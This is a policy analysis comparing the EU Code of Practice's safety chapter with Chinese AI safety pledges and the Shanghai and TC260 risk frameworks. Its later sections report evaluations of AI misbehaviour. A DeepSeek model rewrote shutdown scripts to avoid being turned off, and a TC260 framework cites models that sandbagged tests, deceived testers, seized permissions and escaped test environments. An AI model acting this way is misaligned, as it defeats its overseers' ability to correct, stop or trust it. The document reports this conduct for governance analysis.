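| Update the report on a top model | At least every six months, with exceptions |

Suppose a company learns on March 1 that a planned training run will exceed 10²⁵ operations. It must notify the Commission by March 15. If it waits until then, it must confirm its Framework by April 12, even if the model will not be ready until autumn. The Framework therefore usually exists before the developer knows how its model will perform in the final tests.

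### From a list of risks to a decision

In the full assessment, the company identifies the risks, analyzes them, decides whether they are acceptable and, if they are not, adds safeguards and starts again.

**Identification.** Every signatory must assess four "specified" risks, whatever it thinks of their likelihood.

| Specified risk | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Enabling attacks or accidents, including by significantly lowering the barriers for malicious actors or increasing the damage they could do |
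| Loss of control | People losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model |
| Cyber offence | Enabling large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, including on critical infrastructure |
| Harmful manipulation | Enabling the strategic distortion of beliefs or behavior by targeting large populations or high-stakes decision-makers |

The first three also appear in the company frameworks. Manipulation is rarer there, although OpenAI's 2023 framework tracked persuasion. The Code's cyber offence category is broader than SB 53's because it includes models that help human attackers.

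The company must then look for further systemic risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. Samwald and colleagues suggest examples including major accidents, loss of privacy, concentration of power and child sexual abuse material. These risks count as systemic only if they are specific to the most advanced capabilities and meet the rest of the legal definition, so a company has considerable room to conclude that none do. For each risk it identifies, the company writes scenarios of how the harm could occur.

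**Analysis.** The company gathers background information, tests the model, maps how each scenario could unfold, and estimates the probability and severity of the harm. The estimates can be words such as "moderate" or numerical ranges in percentages or euros.

The Code's Safety and Security chapter requires testers to try to bring out everything the model can do, and to at least match the skill of the people likely to misuse it. They must also reduce the chance that the model deliberately underperforms. Where appropriate, they need access to a version with the fewest safeguards. They also need enough time, and the chapter gives 20 business days as appropriate for most tests. The company must also have independent outsiders test the model, unless the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier model that qualifies as safe, or the company has looked for qualified evaluators and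 failed to appoint any. If it has failed to appoint any, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk.

Much of this has to be "at least state-of-the-art", which the glossary defines as going beyond best practice. Best practice means the methods that providers of such models accept as the best. If one laboratory develops a better way to measure how much a model can help with biological weapons and the others adopt it, a signatory that keeps using the old test will find it hard to claim that it still complies. This pushes signatories toward similar testing more strongly than anything in SB 53 does.

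To judge whether risks are acceptable, the company must define measurable tiers of model capability for each of the four specified risks. At least one tier must be beyond what the current model has reached, so that there is always a further threshold to monitor. For other risks, the company may use different criteria if tiers are unsuitable.

The company must then apply a safety margin to allow for improvements after the tests, abilities the testers failed to bring out, and safeguards that users might get around. Suppose its next biological tier begins when a model raises novices' success at simulated attack steps by 20 percentage points, and the company's trial finds a rise of 14 points. If the company thinks better prompting and new tools could add another 8, it should treat the model as having reached that tier and apply the tier's safeguards. The chapter requires the margin to be "appropriate"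 but gives no figure.

Under Measure 4.2, signatories will "only proceed" with developing, releasing or using a model if they determine that its systemic risks are acceptable. If the risks are not acceptable, or soon will not be, the signatory must take steps before it proceeds. These include withholding, restricting, withdrawing or recalling the model "as necessary", adding safeguards, and repeating the assessment.

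As with the similar promise in the Seoul Commitments, the effect depends on how each company defines "acceptable". Companies must define it in advance, which CSET considered an important protection against loosening the standard when a release is near. The protection is only partial, because the chapter sets no explicit waiting period between an update to the Framework and a release. A company could therefore raise a tier shortly before launch, but it would have to explain the change to the AI Office in a changelog and defend the result again in its report on the model.

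The duty to give reasons also limits which thresholds a developer can choose. The specified biological risk explicitly includes lowering the barriers for malicious actors. A developer that set its threshold at the design of a new pathogen, as SB 53 allows, would therefore have to justify to the AI Office why a model that can coach a novice is acceptable. It might point to strong filters, but it could not leave novices out of its analysis. The Code thus does more than California's law to make developers' decisions consistent, although two developers could still disagree about how much help is too much.

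### Safeguards and security

Safety mitigations must be appropriate and able to withstand attempts to defeat them, given how the company releases the model. The chapter gives examples, such as filtering training data, training the model to refuse, and opening access in stages, but requires none of them. Anyone can retrain a model whose weights are public, so the developer of such a model would have to show that its safeguards can withstand retraining, or that the model is safe enough without them.

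The company must define a "Security Goal" that specifies which attackers it intends to keep out. These must include at least insiders and a certain level of non-state group. Insiders include AI models that try to copy themselves out of the company's systems. The non-state group is roughly equal to ten experienced professionals with several months, up to €1 million and major attack infrastructure, but no prior access to the company. The minimum includes protection against a foreign intelligence service only if the company expects such an attack.

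An appendix to the Code lists security controls, including a register of every device that holds the model's weights, encryption with at least 256-bit security, background checks on staff and regular attacks by authorized testers. A company may replace a listed control with another that achieves the same objective. The security commitment does not apply to a model that is less capable than at least one model with downloadable weights, and it ends when the company publishes the weights itself. As open models improve, more closed models will qualify for this exemption.

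The chapter also asks companies to divide responsibility for risk internally. A company could do this by having a board committee oversee the risks, product and research heads manage them, an executive responsible for neither product nor research monitor them, and internal auditors check the whole arrangement.

### The Model Report

The Framework contains general rules, and the Safety and Security Model Report describes how the company applied them to one model. The company must give the report to the AI Office by the time it releases the model. If the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith, the company can submit the full report up to 15 business days later, but it must provide without delay an interim version that includes its reasons for proceeding. The company can redact the report only on the basis of national security law.

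The main part of the report is a detailed justification of why the model's risks are acceptable, including the safety margins. The company must also name the foreseeable conditions under which this justification would fail. For instance, it might write that the justification depends on a filter that blocks nearly all requests for help with pathogens, and would no longer hold if users found a reliable way around the filter. If users did find one, the company would have to update the report. It must also describe how it decided to proceed and whether outsiders influenced the decision.

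The EU Code of Practice asks the company to support its argument with all test results relevant to understanding the risks, a comparison of the risks with and without safeguards, and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. An official can use the samples to check whether a model scored low because it lacked the ability or only because it refused to answer. The company also attaches any available reports from external evaluators and describes how it plans to develop the model over the next six months.

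Under the Code, the company gives a regulator its reasons for deployment. The July 2025 draft of SB 53 would have required the company to publish those reasons in a report.

After release, the company must monitor how the model behaves in use. Unless the model counts as similarly safe or safer, the company must also give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to its most capable version and to the version with the fewest safeguards. It may not retaliate against these evaluators for publishing their findings if they follow certain rules, and it can normally delay publication by no more than 30 business days.

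The company must report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure to the AI Office within two days of learning that its model was involved, a serious cybersecurity breach within five days, a death within 10, and other serious harm within 15. Theft of model weights counts as a cybersecurity breach even if no one has been hurt, so the company must report it within five days. SB 53 requires a report of such a theft only if it causes injury or death.

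### What the public sees

Signatories give the AI Office the complete Framework and Model Report. Measure 10.2 requires them to publish summaries of these documents only "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks". A summary of a Model Report must include high-level descriptions of the results and the safeguards.

Publication is not required for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. To qualify, the model must have no materially different risk scenarios from the reference model, score no higher on relevant benchmarks, and have no known differences that would materially increase the risk. The reference model must have been through the full assessment or already been on the market when the chapter appeared. In either case, the company must know it well and have no reason to think its risks unacceptable. If all of a company's models qualify,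 the company does not have to publish a summary of its Framework either.

Samwald and colleagues give two reasons for removing material from the summaries: details could help people defeat the safeguards, and companies have sensitive commercial information to protect. The AI Act also requires officials to keep what they receive confidential. Those are good reasons to cut passages, but they do not explain why companies should have to publish the summaries only when necessary. The chapter also does not name anyone to decide when publication is necessary. One could argue that it nearly always is, because outside researchers can find errors in a risk assessment only if they can read it. A company that prefers not to publish could reply that the AI Office already has everything it needs.

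CSET regretted this part of the chapter because it "significantly reduces the extent of public scrutiny". California's SB 53 partly makes up for this by requiring the largest American developers to publish a framework. But a European company below SB 53's revenue and compute thresholds, with a model trained on 3 × 10²⁵ operations, would have to give the AI Office a full Framework and might publish nothing.

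### Too strict or too weak?

Meta objected to the whole Code, saying that it restricts innovation and that Europe was on the wrong path with AI, Kroet reported. According to Bertuzzi, the American government accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. xAI said it supported AI safety and would sign the Safety and Security chapter, but it called other parts of the AI Act and the Code "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and the copyright provisions an over-reach, according to Legal60's *Elon Musk's xAI to sign European Union's safety and security code*.

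The safety chapter is detailed enough that a small company would struggle to meet all of it, so smaller firms may simplify some of their reporting and ask the AI Office for help. The detail is mostly about how to test, secure and document a model. The company still applies its own criteria to decide whether the model can be released, which is the question that matters most commercially. xAI accepted this chapter despite criticising the rest of the Code, which suggests that the chapter's demands were tolerable, at least on paper.

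Civil-society groups worried instead that the Code had become too weak. Thirteen independent experts wrote it, consulting a wide range of groups over several drafts, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025). In *Can the EU Code of Practice improve AI transparency*, the Open Data Institute joined other organizations in warning that the last round had concentrated on the companies that provide the models, which may have weakened the standard. Its own analysis dealt mainly with the transparency chapter, so it is not strong evidence that the safety chapter was weakened.

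CSET's assessment is more useful here because it deals with the safety chapter directly. It is largely favorable, judging that the chapter's risk management goes far beyond what companies were doing in mid-2025. At that time, almost no company had defined how much risk it would accept, and fewer than half of the firms in one review reported substantive testing for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale risks. CSET's main reservations were that providers still decide how much risk is acceptable and that outsiders will see little of how they decide.

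## What have Chinese AI companies promised since 2024?

Seventeen Chinese companies signed the AIIA Commitments in December 2024, and five more had joined by July 2025. They promised to set up safety teams, test their models, protect data and tell the public about risks. They did not promise to publish a safety framework, set capability thresholds or hold back a dangerous model. Three of the 17 also signed the Seoul Commitments, which include the three promises missing from the AIIA Commitments.

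### Who is behind the pledge

The Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA) is a consortium guided by China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT). The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the same ministry, runs the alliance's secretariat and drafted the Commitments. CAICT also has a central role in national AI standards and safety evaluations, according to *AI Safety in China #24*, a newsletter from the Beijing-based AI safety organization Concordia AI.

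In *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, Singer (2025) argues that the ministry's backing gives the pledge particular weight because Chinese industry initiatives usually follow government priorities closely. In 2019 and 2020, AIIA working groups under CAICT officials issued recommendations and a joint "self-discipline" pledge, which Singer describes as the foundation for China's later regulations on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. The AIIA Commitments are not legally binding, but the think tank that drafted them also helps write the industry's standards.

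### The six commitments

The China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024) consist of a preamble and six commitments.

In Commitment I, which covers organization, each company promises to name a leader responsible for AI safety and set up specialized teams to assess risks. It also promises to manage risk throughout development and deployment, with clear procedures for identifying and reducing it. Finally, it agrees to define "realistic safety risk baselines" and take "appropriate" safety measures when it open-sources a model.

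In Commitment II, companies promise to have experts red-team their models (attack them to find weaknesses) before every release or update. For large models, the tests focus on general understanding, reasoning and decision-making, and on performance in industry, education, healthcare, finance and law. Such tests could reveal that a medical chatbot recommends the wrong dose, but could easily miss that the same model can coach a novice in making a pathogen, because the commitment doesn't name any dangerous capabilities to test for.

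In Commitment III, companies promise to check their training data for poisoning (tampering meant to corrupt the model), encrypt operational data and control who can see it. They also promise to prevent their models from leaking business secrets or users' private information.

In Commitment IV, the companies promise to monitor and protect the hardware and software their AI systems run on, carry out regular penetration tests, and prepare an emergency plan that assigns responsibilities. Neither of these commitments mentions model weights, which nearly all the published company frameworks cover.

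Under Commitment V, companies disclose their safety governance measures and give clear information about each model's capabilities, suitable uses and limitations. They can inform the public of risks through model documentation or service agreements.

In Commitment VI, companies promise to research risks in new applications, including bias, discrimination and "uncontrollable elements" in agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) and in embodied AI, such as robots. They also promise to share their findings and develop AI that helps with pressing social problems.

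The only phrase in the Commitments that comes close to a capability threshold is "risk baselines", which they do not define. The Chinese text says these baselines should "fit actual needs", which leaves companies plenty of room to decide what they are. CAICT's *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026), a report on AI safety governance, uses the similar term "safety baseline" for security requirements and entry standards that a developer sets when it designs a system. For frontier risks, the report separately recommends "risk criteria" that determine how much risk a company will accept, and gives OpenAI's Preparedness Framework as an example. CAICT is therefore familiar with the Western approach, but did not write it into the Commitments.

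Signatories promise red-team testing, but the Commitments let each company decide how to respond to the results. If a red team found that a new model could guide a novice in making a biological weapon, the company's own procedures should include some response, but it could release the model with a warning in the documentation without clearly breaking any of the six commitments. The preamble makes signatories "subject to the oversight of all stakeholders" but names no inspector or penalty.

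### The signatories

| Kind of company | First signatories |
|---|---|
| Internet and cloud | Alibaba, Ant Group, Baidu, Tencent, Volcano Engine (ByteDance's cloud arm) |
| Model startups | 01.AI, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Zhipu |
| Older AI specialists | 4Paradigm, iFlytek, Megvii, SenseTime |
| Telecoms and equipment | China Mobile, China Telecom's AI subsidiary, Huawei |
| Cybersecurity | 360 |

Most of China's leading model developers are on this list. Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, is not, and it was not among the five companies that joined in 2025 either. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) called the pledge the strongest collective position on AI safety that Chinese industry had yet taken.

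### What changed from Seoul

A month after the Commitments appeared, Singer compared them with the Seoul text. He found similar and sometimes identical language, and saw this as good reason to think that the Seoul text had directly inspired the Chinese pledge. The table shows what the AIIA kept, dropped and added.

| Subject | Seoul Commitments | AIIA Commitments | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal responsibility | Assign roles and resources | Name a leader and set up specialized teams | Kept |
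| Testing | Assess severe risks, including before deployment | Red-team before a release or update; no severe risks named | Kept in part |
| Public information | Be transparent, except about sensitive matters | Disclose governance measures, capabilities, limitations and risks | Kept |
| Published safety framework | Publish one by the February 2025 summit | No such promise | Dropped |
| Thresholds | Define when severe risks become intolerable | Define "realistic" risk baselines | Dropped |
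| Withholding a model | Do not develop or deploy it if risks cannot be kept below the thresholds | No such promise | Dropped |
| Data and infrastructure | Less detailed | Poisoning checks, encryption, penetration tests, emergency plans | Expanded |
| Open-source releases | No specific line | Take "appropriate" safety measures | Added |

Singer's title describes the Chinese firms as converging with Western companies, which overstates the similarity. He wrote that both texts promise red-teaming to identify severe threats, but Commitment II concentrates on ordinary reliability. The AIIA text also dropped the promises that could stop a release, which cover red lines and what companies do when a model reaches them. Singer acknowledged that the Seoul text is "fundamentally focused" on these, and without them the two documents mostly share routine good practice.

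Singer suggested an economic reason for the omission. China wants AI to boost growth, and red lines might have looked too restrictive when the government was trying to ease lasting worries about overregulation after its earlier crackdown on technology companies. This is plausible, but Singer offered it only as a possibility. The line on open source is easier to explain, since Chinese developers compete best internationally with open models.

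### The three companies that signed both

Zhipu was the only Chinese company to sign in Seoul. The organizers had approached others, according to Singer, who thought their absence did not necessarily mean a lack of interest. MLex (2025) reported that MiniMax and 01.AI joined on February 7, 2025, along with Nvidia and the American startup Magic.

All three Chinese companies were then committed to everything that had been dropped from the AIIA text, including publishing a framework by the Paris summit. None of them met that deadline. Zhipu had almost nine months to prepare. MiniMax and 01.AI joined on a Friday and the summit opened the following Monday, so they either had a framework nearly finished or expected to miss the deadline.

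Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, Huawei and Tencent have made none of the promises in the Seoul Commitments, which Zhipu signed. Zhipu would break those commitments if it released a model without setting any thresholds for biological risk, but DeepSeek could do the same without breaking any pledge it has signed.

### The 2025 revision

Within weeks, CAICT asked the signatories to report by March 15, 2025 on how they were implementing the Commitments, including the structure of their safety teams and the datasets they used for safety evaluations. It also encouraged them to share their methods for evaluating risk, and referred to OpenAI's and Anthropic's frameworks, according to Concordia AI.

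A revised text, the *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework* (2025), followed on July 26, 2025, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. It came out under the name of the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a network of universities, state-backed laboratories and think tanks that presents itself as China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes. Despite its title, the document is only a list of seven short commitments, the first five of which are essentially the same as before.

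Commitment VI changed most. Companies now promise to strengthen their assessment of how people could abuse AI "in frontier fields" and to prevent abuse in high-risk scenarios. This moves the pledge closer to the misuse risks in Western frameworks, but it does not define these fields or scenarios. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) records that CAICT's president, Yu Xiaohui, warned at the same event that people could misuse advanced AI for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which the written pledge does not mention.

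The revision also removed the references to agents and embodied AI, along with the phrase "uncontrollable elements", which was the closest the 2024 text came to mentioning loss of control. The new Commitment VII is about taking part in international dialogue, sharing good practice and teaching the public about AI.

The five new signatories were the phone makers Honor and Vivo, the telecoms equipment maker ZTE, and the security companies Sangfor and Qi An-Xin. None is a leading developer of frontier models, so the expanded pledge covered few more of the models that could pose severe risks. CAICT also reported that 18 companies had disclosed 43 practices under the original six commitments, which Concordia AI judged fairly generic.

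AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (2025) reported that DeepSeek was "conspicuously absent" from this second round, but it is unclear what DeepSeek was absent from. The 2025 text attributes the pledge to CnAISDA's members, and CAICT's announcement lists no company signatories. CAICT's 2026 report counts 22 signatories for the December 2024 Commitments and gives no separate number for the revision. Concordia AI describes the five newcomers as joining the original 17, which included DeepSeek. These sources do not show that DeepSeek withdrew, or that it or any other particular company has accepted the new wording on abuse.

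### The pledges of 2026

The 2026 pledges were about agents. Thirteen companies signed AIIA's agent safety commitments in early February, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*. Soon afterwards, the rapid spread of an agent program called OpenClaw led several Chinese agencies to issue security warnings. TechNode's *Chinese internet firms sign AI agent data protection pact* (2026) reports that the China Internet Association, a different industry body, released a pact in July on how agents handle personal information, and that Baidu and other internet companies signed it.

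CAICT and 19 other organizations, including Alibaba, Huawei, Tencent and Xiaomi, launched a broader Self-Discipline Convention on AI Agent Development on November 4. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Tech Giants and State Academy Issue National Self-Discipline Pact* (2026) lists the convention's eight measures. Four cover trust and verification, security, internal governance and user protection. The other four promote shared infrastructure, compatibility between companies' agents, industrial use and wider access. The founding companies accept oversight by industry associations and the public. ChinaTechNews' summary of the measures includes no capability thresholds or conditions for withholding an agent.

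A convention that also aims to put more agents into factories and shops differs in kind from a frontier safety framework, although better verification and security would reduce some of the serious harm that agents can cause. Over two years of pledges, Chinese companies have added promises about privacy and compatibility but hardly any about when they would stop developing or deploying a model.

### A global norm, a signal abroad or groundwork for standards?

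Singer saw the Commitments as Chinese adoption of an international norm. In his account, China often prepares to join an international effort by launching a domestic version in its own political language, because a policy idea lasts longer in China if people can trace it to Chinese roots. In 2023, for example, China announced its Global AI Governance Initiative two weeks before it signed the Bletchley Declaration, the statement from the first international AI safety summit. The borrowed wording and CAICT's use of OpenAI's and Anthropic's frameworks as models support his view.

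He also thought the pledge could foreshadow more Chinese companies signing the Seoul Commitments. Two signed within two weeks, but no others had followed by September 2025, according to CAICT's count. CAICT now recommends risk criteria, and Shanghai AI Laboratory has published a framework with red lines, but the companies have not included risk criteria or red lines in a joint pledge.

There is also evidence that the pledges are partly a message to foreigners. The 2024 Commitments came out seven weeks before the Paris summit, and the revision appeared under CnAISDA's name at a conference full of foreign guests. AI Frontiers described CnAISDA as designed primarily to be China's voice in global AI governance, and in October 2025 it had no dedicated staff or budget. CAICT's announcement of the revision noted that foreign colleagues had highly praised the companies' voluntary commitments. The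 preamble calls self-discipline key to gaining the trust of "society" in Chinese, but of "the international community" in the official English translation. The state-run China Daily also pointed out that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* had highlighted the 17 companies' pledge.

The Chinese pledge was probably not meant mainly for foreigners. If it had been, it would probably have included thresholds, which were central to the Seoul text and easy to promise when no inspector would check them. Its provisions on encrypted databases and penetration tests are unlikely to impress a foreign audience. CAICT also would not have needed to request internal details if the announcement had been the main purpose.

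The pledge's contents are more consistent with preparation for state standards. MIIT set up an AI standards committee with a working group on safety and governance in December 2024, the same month that the companies signed. In March 2025 the committee published a draft plan to develop standards on governance, infrastructure, data and models within two to three years. The plan covered many of the same subjects as the Commitments. A year later, the cybersecurity standards committee TC260 created an AI safety working group, with Wei Kai, a CAICT official, as a vice-chair. TC260 named agent safety as a priority for 2026 two months after AIIA's agent pledge. In *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026), Concordia AI expected a basic agent security standard to come first.

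Other state measures overlap with the pledge more loosely. In April 2026, MIIT and nine other institutions issued rules requiring companies to set up AI ethics committees, which resemble the safety teams in Commitment I but come from China's system of research ethics. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) reported in July that authorities had begun building a benchmark for problems such as data leaks and hallucinations. These problems are closer to Commitments II and III than to anything in the Seoul text.

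The overlap does not prove that the pledges produced the standards. TC260 had published the first version of its AI Safety Governance Framework three months before the AIIA Commitments, so the companies may have been promising what they already expected the state to require. Singer's precedent from 2019 and 2020 is suggestive, but it is only one case. Preparation is still the strongest of the three explanations, because it accounts for both the contents of the pledge and CAICT's later work. CAICT is now leading work on an industry standard for managing AI risks, with specific requirements for organization, procedures and risk control. Commitment I covers the same subjects, and if the finished standard covers nothing more, a company could meet it without deciding which model it would refuse to release.

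## What do the Chinese risk-management frameworks contain?

Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI wrote a framework for developers to adopt, which includes the red lines that Chinese companies left out of their joint pledges. A developer that followed it would suspend a model that crossed a red line. China's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, also has a framework, which covers nearly everything that can go wrong with AI and has given more attention to dangerous models with each yearly version. Both frameworks are voluntary.

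### How the Shanghai framework works

Shanghai AI Laboratory, a nonprofit research institute, and Concordia AI published version 1.0 of their risk-management framework in July 2025 and version 2.0 a year later. They meant it as an example for developers of general-purpose models (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, 2026). In November 2026, Concordia AI and Zhipu (now Z.AI) published a companion for models with downloadable weights, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026).

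The process has six stages, in which a developer identifies risks, sets thresholds, analyzes the model, evaluates the result, reduces risk, and governs the whole process through risk committees and review boards. The analysis starts before training, when the developer predicts the model's abilities from scaling laws (regularities that link performance to the size of a training run). It continues with tests before release and monitoring afterwards.

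For each risk, the analysis looks at three things together:

- **Deployment environment** is where and how people use the model, including who oversees it and which laws apply.
- **Threat source** is whoever or whatever could set off the harm, such as a criminal, a careless operator or the model itself.
- **Enabling capability** is what the model can do without added safeguards. The most important abilities are "bottlenecks", whose presence or absence most directly decides whether the harm can happen.

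Suppose a model can spot the mistake in a failed laboratory procedure. Lack of that skill could be what stops a novice who has found instructions for making a pathogen from getting them to work. The risk is lower if the novice can reach the model only through a monitored service that checks customers' identities than if anyone can download it, although the model's capability is the same in both cases.

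The developer compares the result with red lines, which are outcomes the framework treats as unacceptable, and yellow lines, which are early warnings that call for stronger safety and security measures. One biological red line in version 1.0 is "lowering barriers to acquiring and proliferating harmful biological agents". Under that wording, a model that coaches novices could cross the line even if it can't design a new pathogen, but the phrase alone doesn't specify how far the barriers have to fall.

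For biological risks, the framework prescribes tests such as WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions on hazardous knowledge, and LAB-Bench, which covers practical research tasks. Neither is enough on its own to establish that a model has made an attack easier. Someone has to judge what the scores imply about real attacks, and Tse and colleagues recommend a holistic judgment across all the dimensions instead of a separate test for each.

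The lines divide models into three zones.

| Zone | Models in general | Models with downloadable weights |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Routine deployment with continuous monitoring | Full release of the weights, if the risk is acceptable even after others modify the model |
| Yellow | Stronger mitigations and controlled deployment | Staged release, access for vetted users, or a hosted service while the developer considers releasing the weights |
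| Red | Suspension of development, deployment or both | Suspension of release until a new evaluation |

The AIIA Commitments have no equivalent to the red zone. The red zone is written as a firm rule, but each developer decides which zone its own model is in.

### The rules for open weights

In the yellow zone, version 2.0 relies on identity checks for users, restrictions on the model's inputs and outputs, and oversight of where people deploy it. A developer loses all three when it publishes the weights. Many leading Chinese developers publish their weights, so the November 2026 companion probably matters more to them than the general framework.

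Tse and colleagues set lower capability thresholds for open-weight models than for closed ones, because more people can misuse an open-weight model and nobody can withdraw it. The developer also has to assess the most dangerous version that a well-resourced team could make from the weights, and should attempt such modifications itself before release. Removing the safeguards from the largest models takes expertise and a lot of computing power, but one team can do it and publish the modified model for ordinary users to download.

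Technical defenses are weak so far. Retraining a model on as few as ten unrelated examples has defeated methods meant to make it forget dangerous knowledge. Filtering hazardous material out of the training data works better, because a user can't reactivate something the model never learned. But the user can still supply the missing information in a prompt or through a search tool.

The companion also uses a fourth dimension, societal resilience, which is how well a society can withstand and recover from the harm. A model crosses a threshold when the other three dimensions together exceed what society can absorb. A model that is too dangerous today might therefore become acceptable once DNA suppliers screen every order for dangerous sequences. This is a reasonable way to think about risk, but it makes the threshold harder for outsiders to check, because a developer that wants to release a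 stronger model can argue that society has become more resilient.

Tse and colleagues also want developers to compare a release with what is already available. An open model that only does what cheap tools can already do adds little risk, and a model well below the frontier needs only light checks. They acknowledge that many small increases in risk can add up to a large one even if each release looks acceptable, so they ask developers to review the trend periodically.

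Their example of a staged release is Zhipu's own GLM-5.3, from August 2026. The company cited the risk of misuse and first let vetted security partners test the model in controlled settings. It then widened access, and published the full weights after finishing its safety evaluations. The yellow zone calls for this approach, but the companion came out three months after the release and can't have caused it.

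### What the tests found

In July 2025, Shanghai AI Laboratory published *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which applied version 1.0 of the framework to recent frontier models. Concordia AI ran the biological and chemical tests, according to the report's acknowledgments. In February 2026, the laboratory updated the report with version 1.5, published under the same title (2026), which covers five of the original seven areas.

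| Risk area | Result in July 2025 | Version 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber offense | No model crossed the yellow line | More complex attack scenarios |
| Biological and chemical risks | The testers could not rule out the yellow zone for most models | Not covered |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Most models in the yellow zone | Models persuading other models |
| Uncontrolled AI research and development | No model crossed the yellow line | Agents that go wrong as they expand their own memory and tools |
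| Strategic deception and scheming | Most models green, certain reasoning models yellow | Updated assessment |
| Self-replication | Most models green, certain reasoning models yellow | Updated assessment |
| Collusion between AI systems | No zone in the summary of results | Not covered |

No model crossed a red line in 2025. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, did worse than others on deception and self-replication. Most models were in the yellow zone for persuasion because they influenced people effectively.

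Under the framework, the persuasion result calls for stronger mitigations and controlled deployment. Under the November 2026 companion, an open-weight model in the yellow zone could not go straight to a full release. But the laboratory was reporting on a whole field of models, and its ratings do not oblige any developer to change anything. The biological result left Chen and colleagues uncertain, and they concluded that stronger claims would need detailed threat modeling and deeper assessment. The same kind of uncertainty led OpenAI and Google DeepMind to add safeguards that year.

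Version 1.5 left out this area, where the 2025 results were least certain. It mainly added mitigations that the laboratory proposed and tested, so it covered in more detail what a developer could do about a risk. Its abstract doesn't assign any model to a zone.

The 2025 results are also old for this field. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported in August 2026 that the risk indices on its monitoring platform had risen severalfold and that multiple models had crossed a key threshold.

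Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) is a more recent test of one company's model. DeepSeek commissioned it but, according to Concordia AI, had no say in the tests or the findings. The evaluation covered cyber offense, biological risks, chemical risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control, the same five areas for which version 2.0 of the Shanghai framework sets red lines. In all five, the model's dangerous capabilities were below those of the best closed and open models. The model could help users find and exploit software vulnerabilities but could not carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself. It scored above human baselines on selected biology benchmarks and might help people troubleshoot laboratory work that has both peaceful and harmful uses.

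The safeguards were less reassuring. When attackers adapted their methods to get around them, the model's safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100. External guardrails, which screen the model's inputs and outputs, restored 18 to 47 points, but someone who downloads the weights can run the model without them.

The model rewrote shutdown scripts to avoid being turned off in 40% of relevant cases without guardrails and in 12% with them. Tse and colleagues left loss of control out of the Shanghai framework's companion because they saw no substantial evidence that releasing weights makes it worse. The DeepSeek result, published the same month, is some evidence that it does, since open release lets users remove the guardrails. It isn't strong evidence, because the model often seemed to detect that it was in a shutdown test and may behave differently in real use.

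Concordia AI's published summary compares DeepSeek's model with its predecessor and its rivals in the framework's risk areas. It does not place the model in the green, yellow or red zone, which is the step that would lead to a release decision.

### How frontier risk entered the TC260 framework

TC260 writes China's national cybersecurity standards and works closely with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) called it China's most influential AI standards body. TC260 has released a new version of its framework every September since 2024. The framework catalogs AI risks and technical and administrative measures against them. A developer's dangerous-capability tests would be a small part of such a catalog.

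TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) aimed to build consensus among governments, companies and researchers in China and abroad. According to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, it already included severe risks, mentioning that AI could give malicious actors knowledge of nuclear or biochemical weapons, and that it might in extreme scenarios become self-aware and escape human control. Geopolitechs compared Version 1.0 to a declaration and the next version to an instruction manual.

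Version 2.0, from September 2025, added preventing loss of control to the governance principles and addressed the misuse of open-source models. Sheehan and Singer saw growing official concern about both subjects. The new version contained more than 30 measures for the different stages of an AI system's life, such as a way for developers to roll back to an earlier version, and logging and watermarking for operators. The technical measures included kill switches.

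SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, from a European project that monitors Chinese standards, singled out another addition, the principles for grading risks. They set five grades, based on where people use the AI, how intelligent it is and how widely they use it. The same model could therefore rank low as a shop assistant and much higher in the control room of a power station. Intelligence comes closest to a capability threshold, but it is only one of the three factors. A model with few users could score low on scale even if one of them could use it to make a weapon.

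### What version 3.0 adds

TC260 released version 3.0 on September 14, 2026. The CAC guided the work, and its data and technology center helped draft it along with research institutes and companies, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026).

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) describes misbehaving models in much more detail than before. It warns that a model pursuing a task may acquire system permissions and outside resources without authorization, get around safeguards, deceive its testers, hide its real abilities or refuse instructions. It cites industry reports of models that disabled shutdown scripts, deliberately performed worse once they noticed they were being tested, or broke out of test environments into real outside systems to improve their scores. The preface also discusses recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up its own development, and whether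 the technology could advance beyond people's ability to predict and control it.

Version 3.0 covers cyberattacks initiated by people and by AI agents. Attackers can now launch complex operations by giving a model instructions in ordinary language. An agent given a legitimate task may also attack a system that blocks its progress, without being told to.

The framework lists faults in both open-weight and closed models. Others can remove or bypass an open-weight model's safeguards, and the developer cannot repair every copy. Closed models have opaque safety mechanisms that are hard for outsiders to audit. This balance probably reflects the importance of open models to Chinese industry. Its principles list promoting innovation as the first priority, and its list of risks includes other countries' export controls on chips and software.

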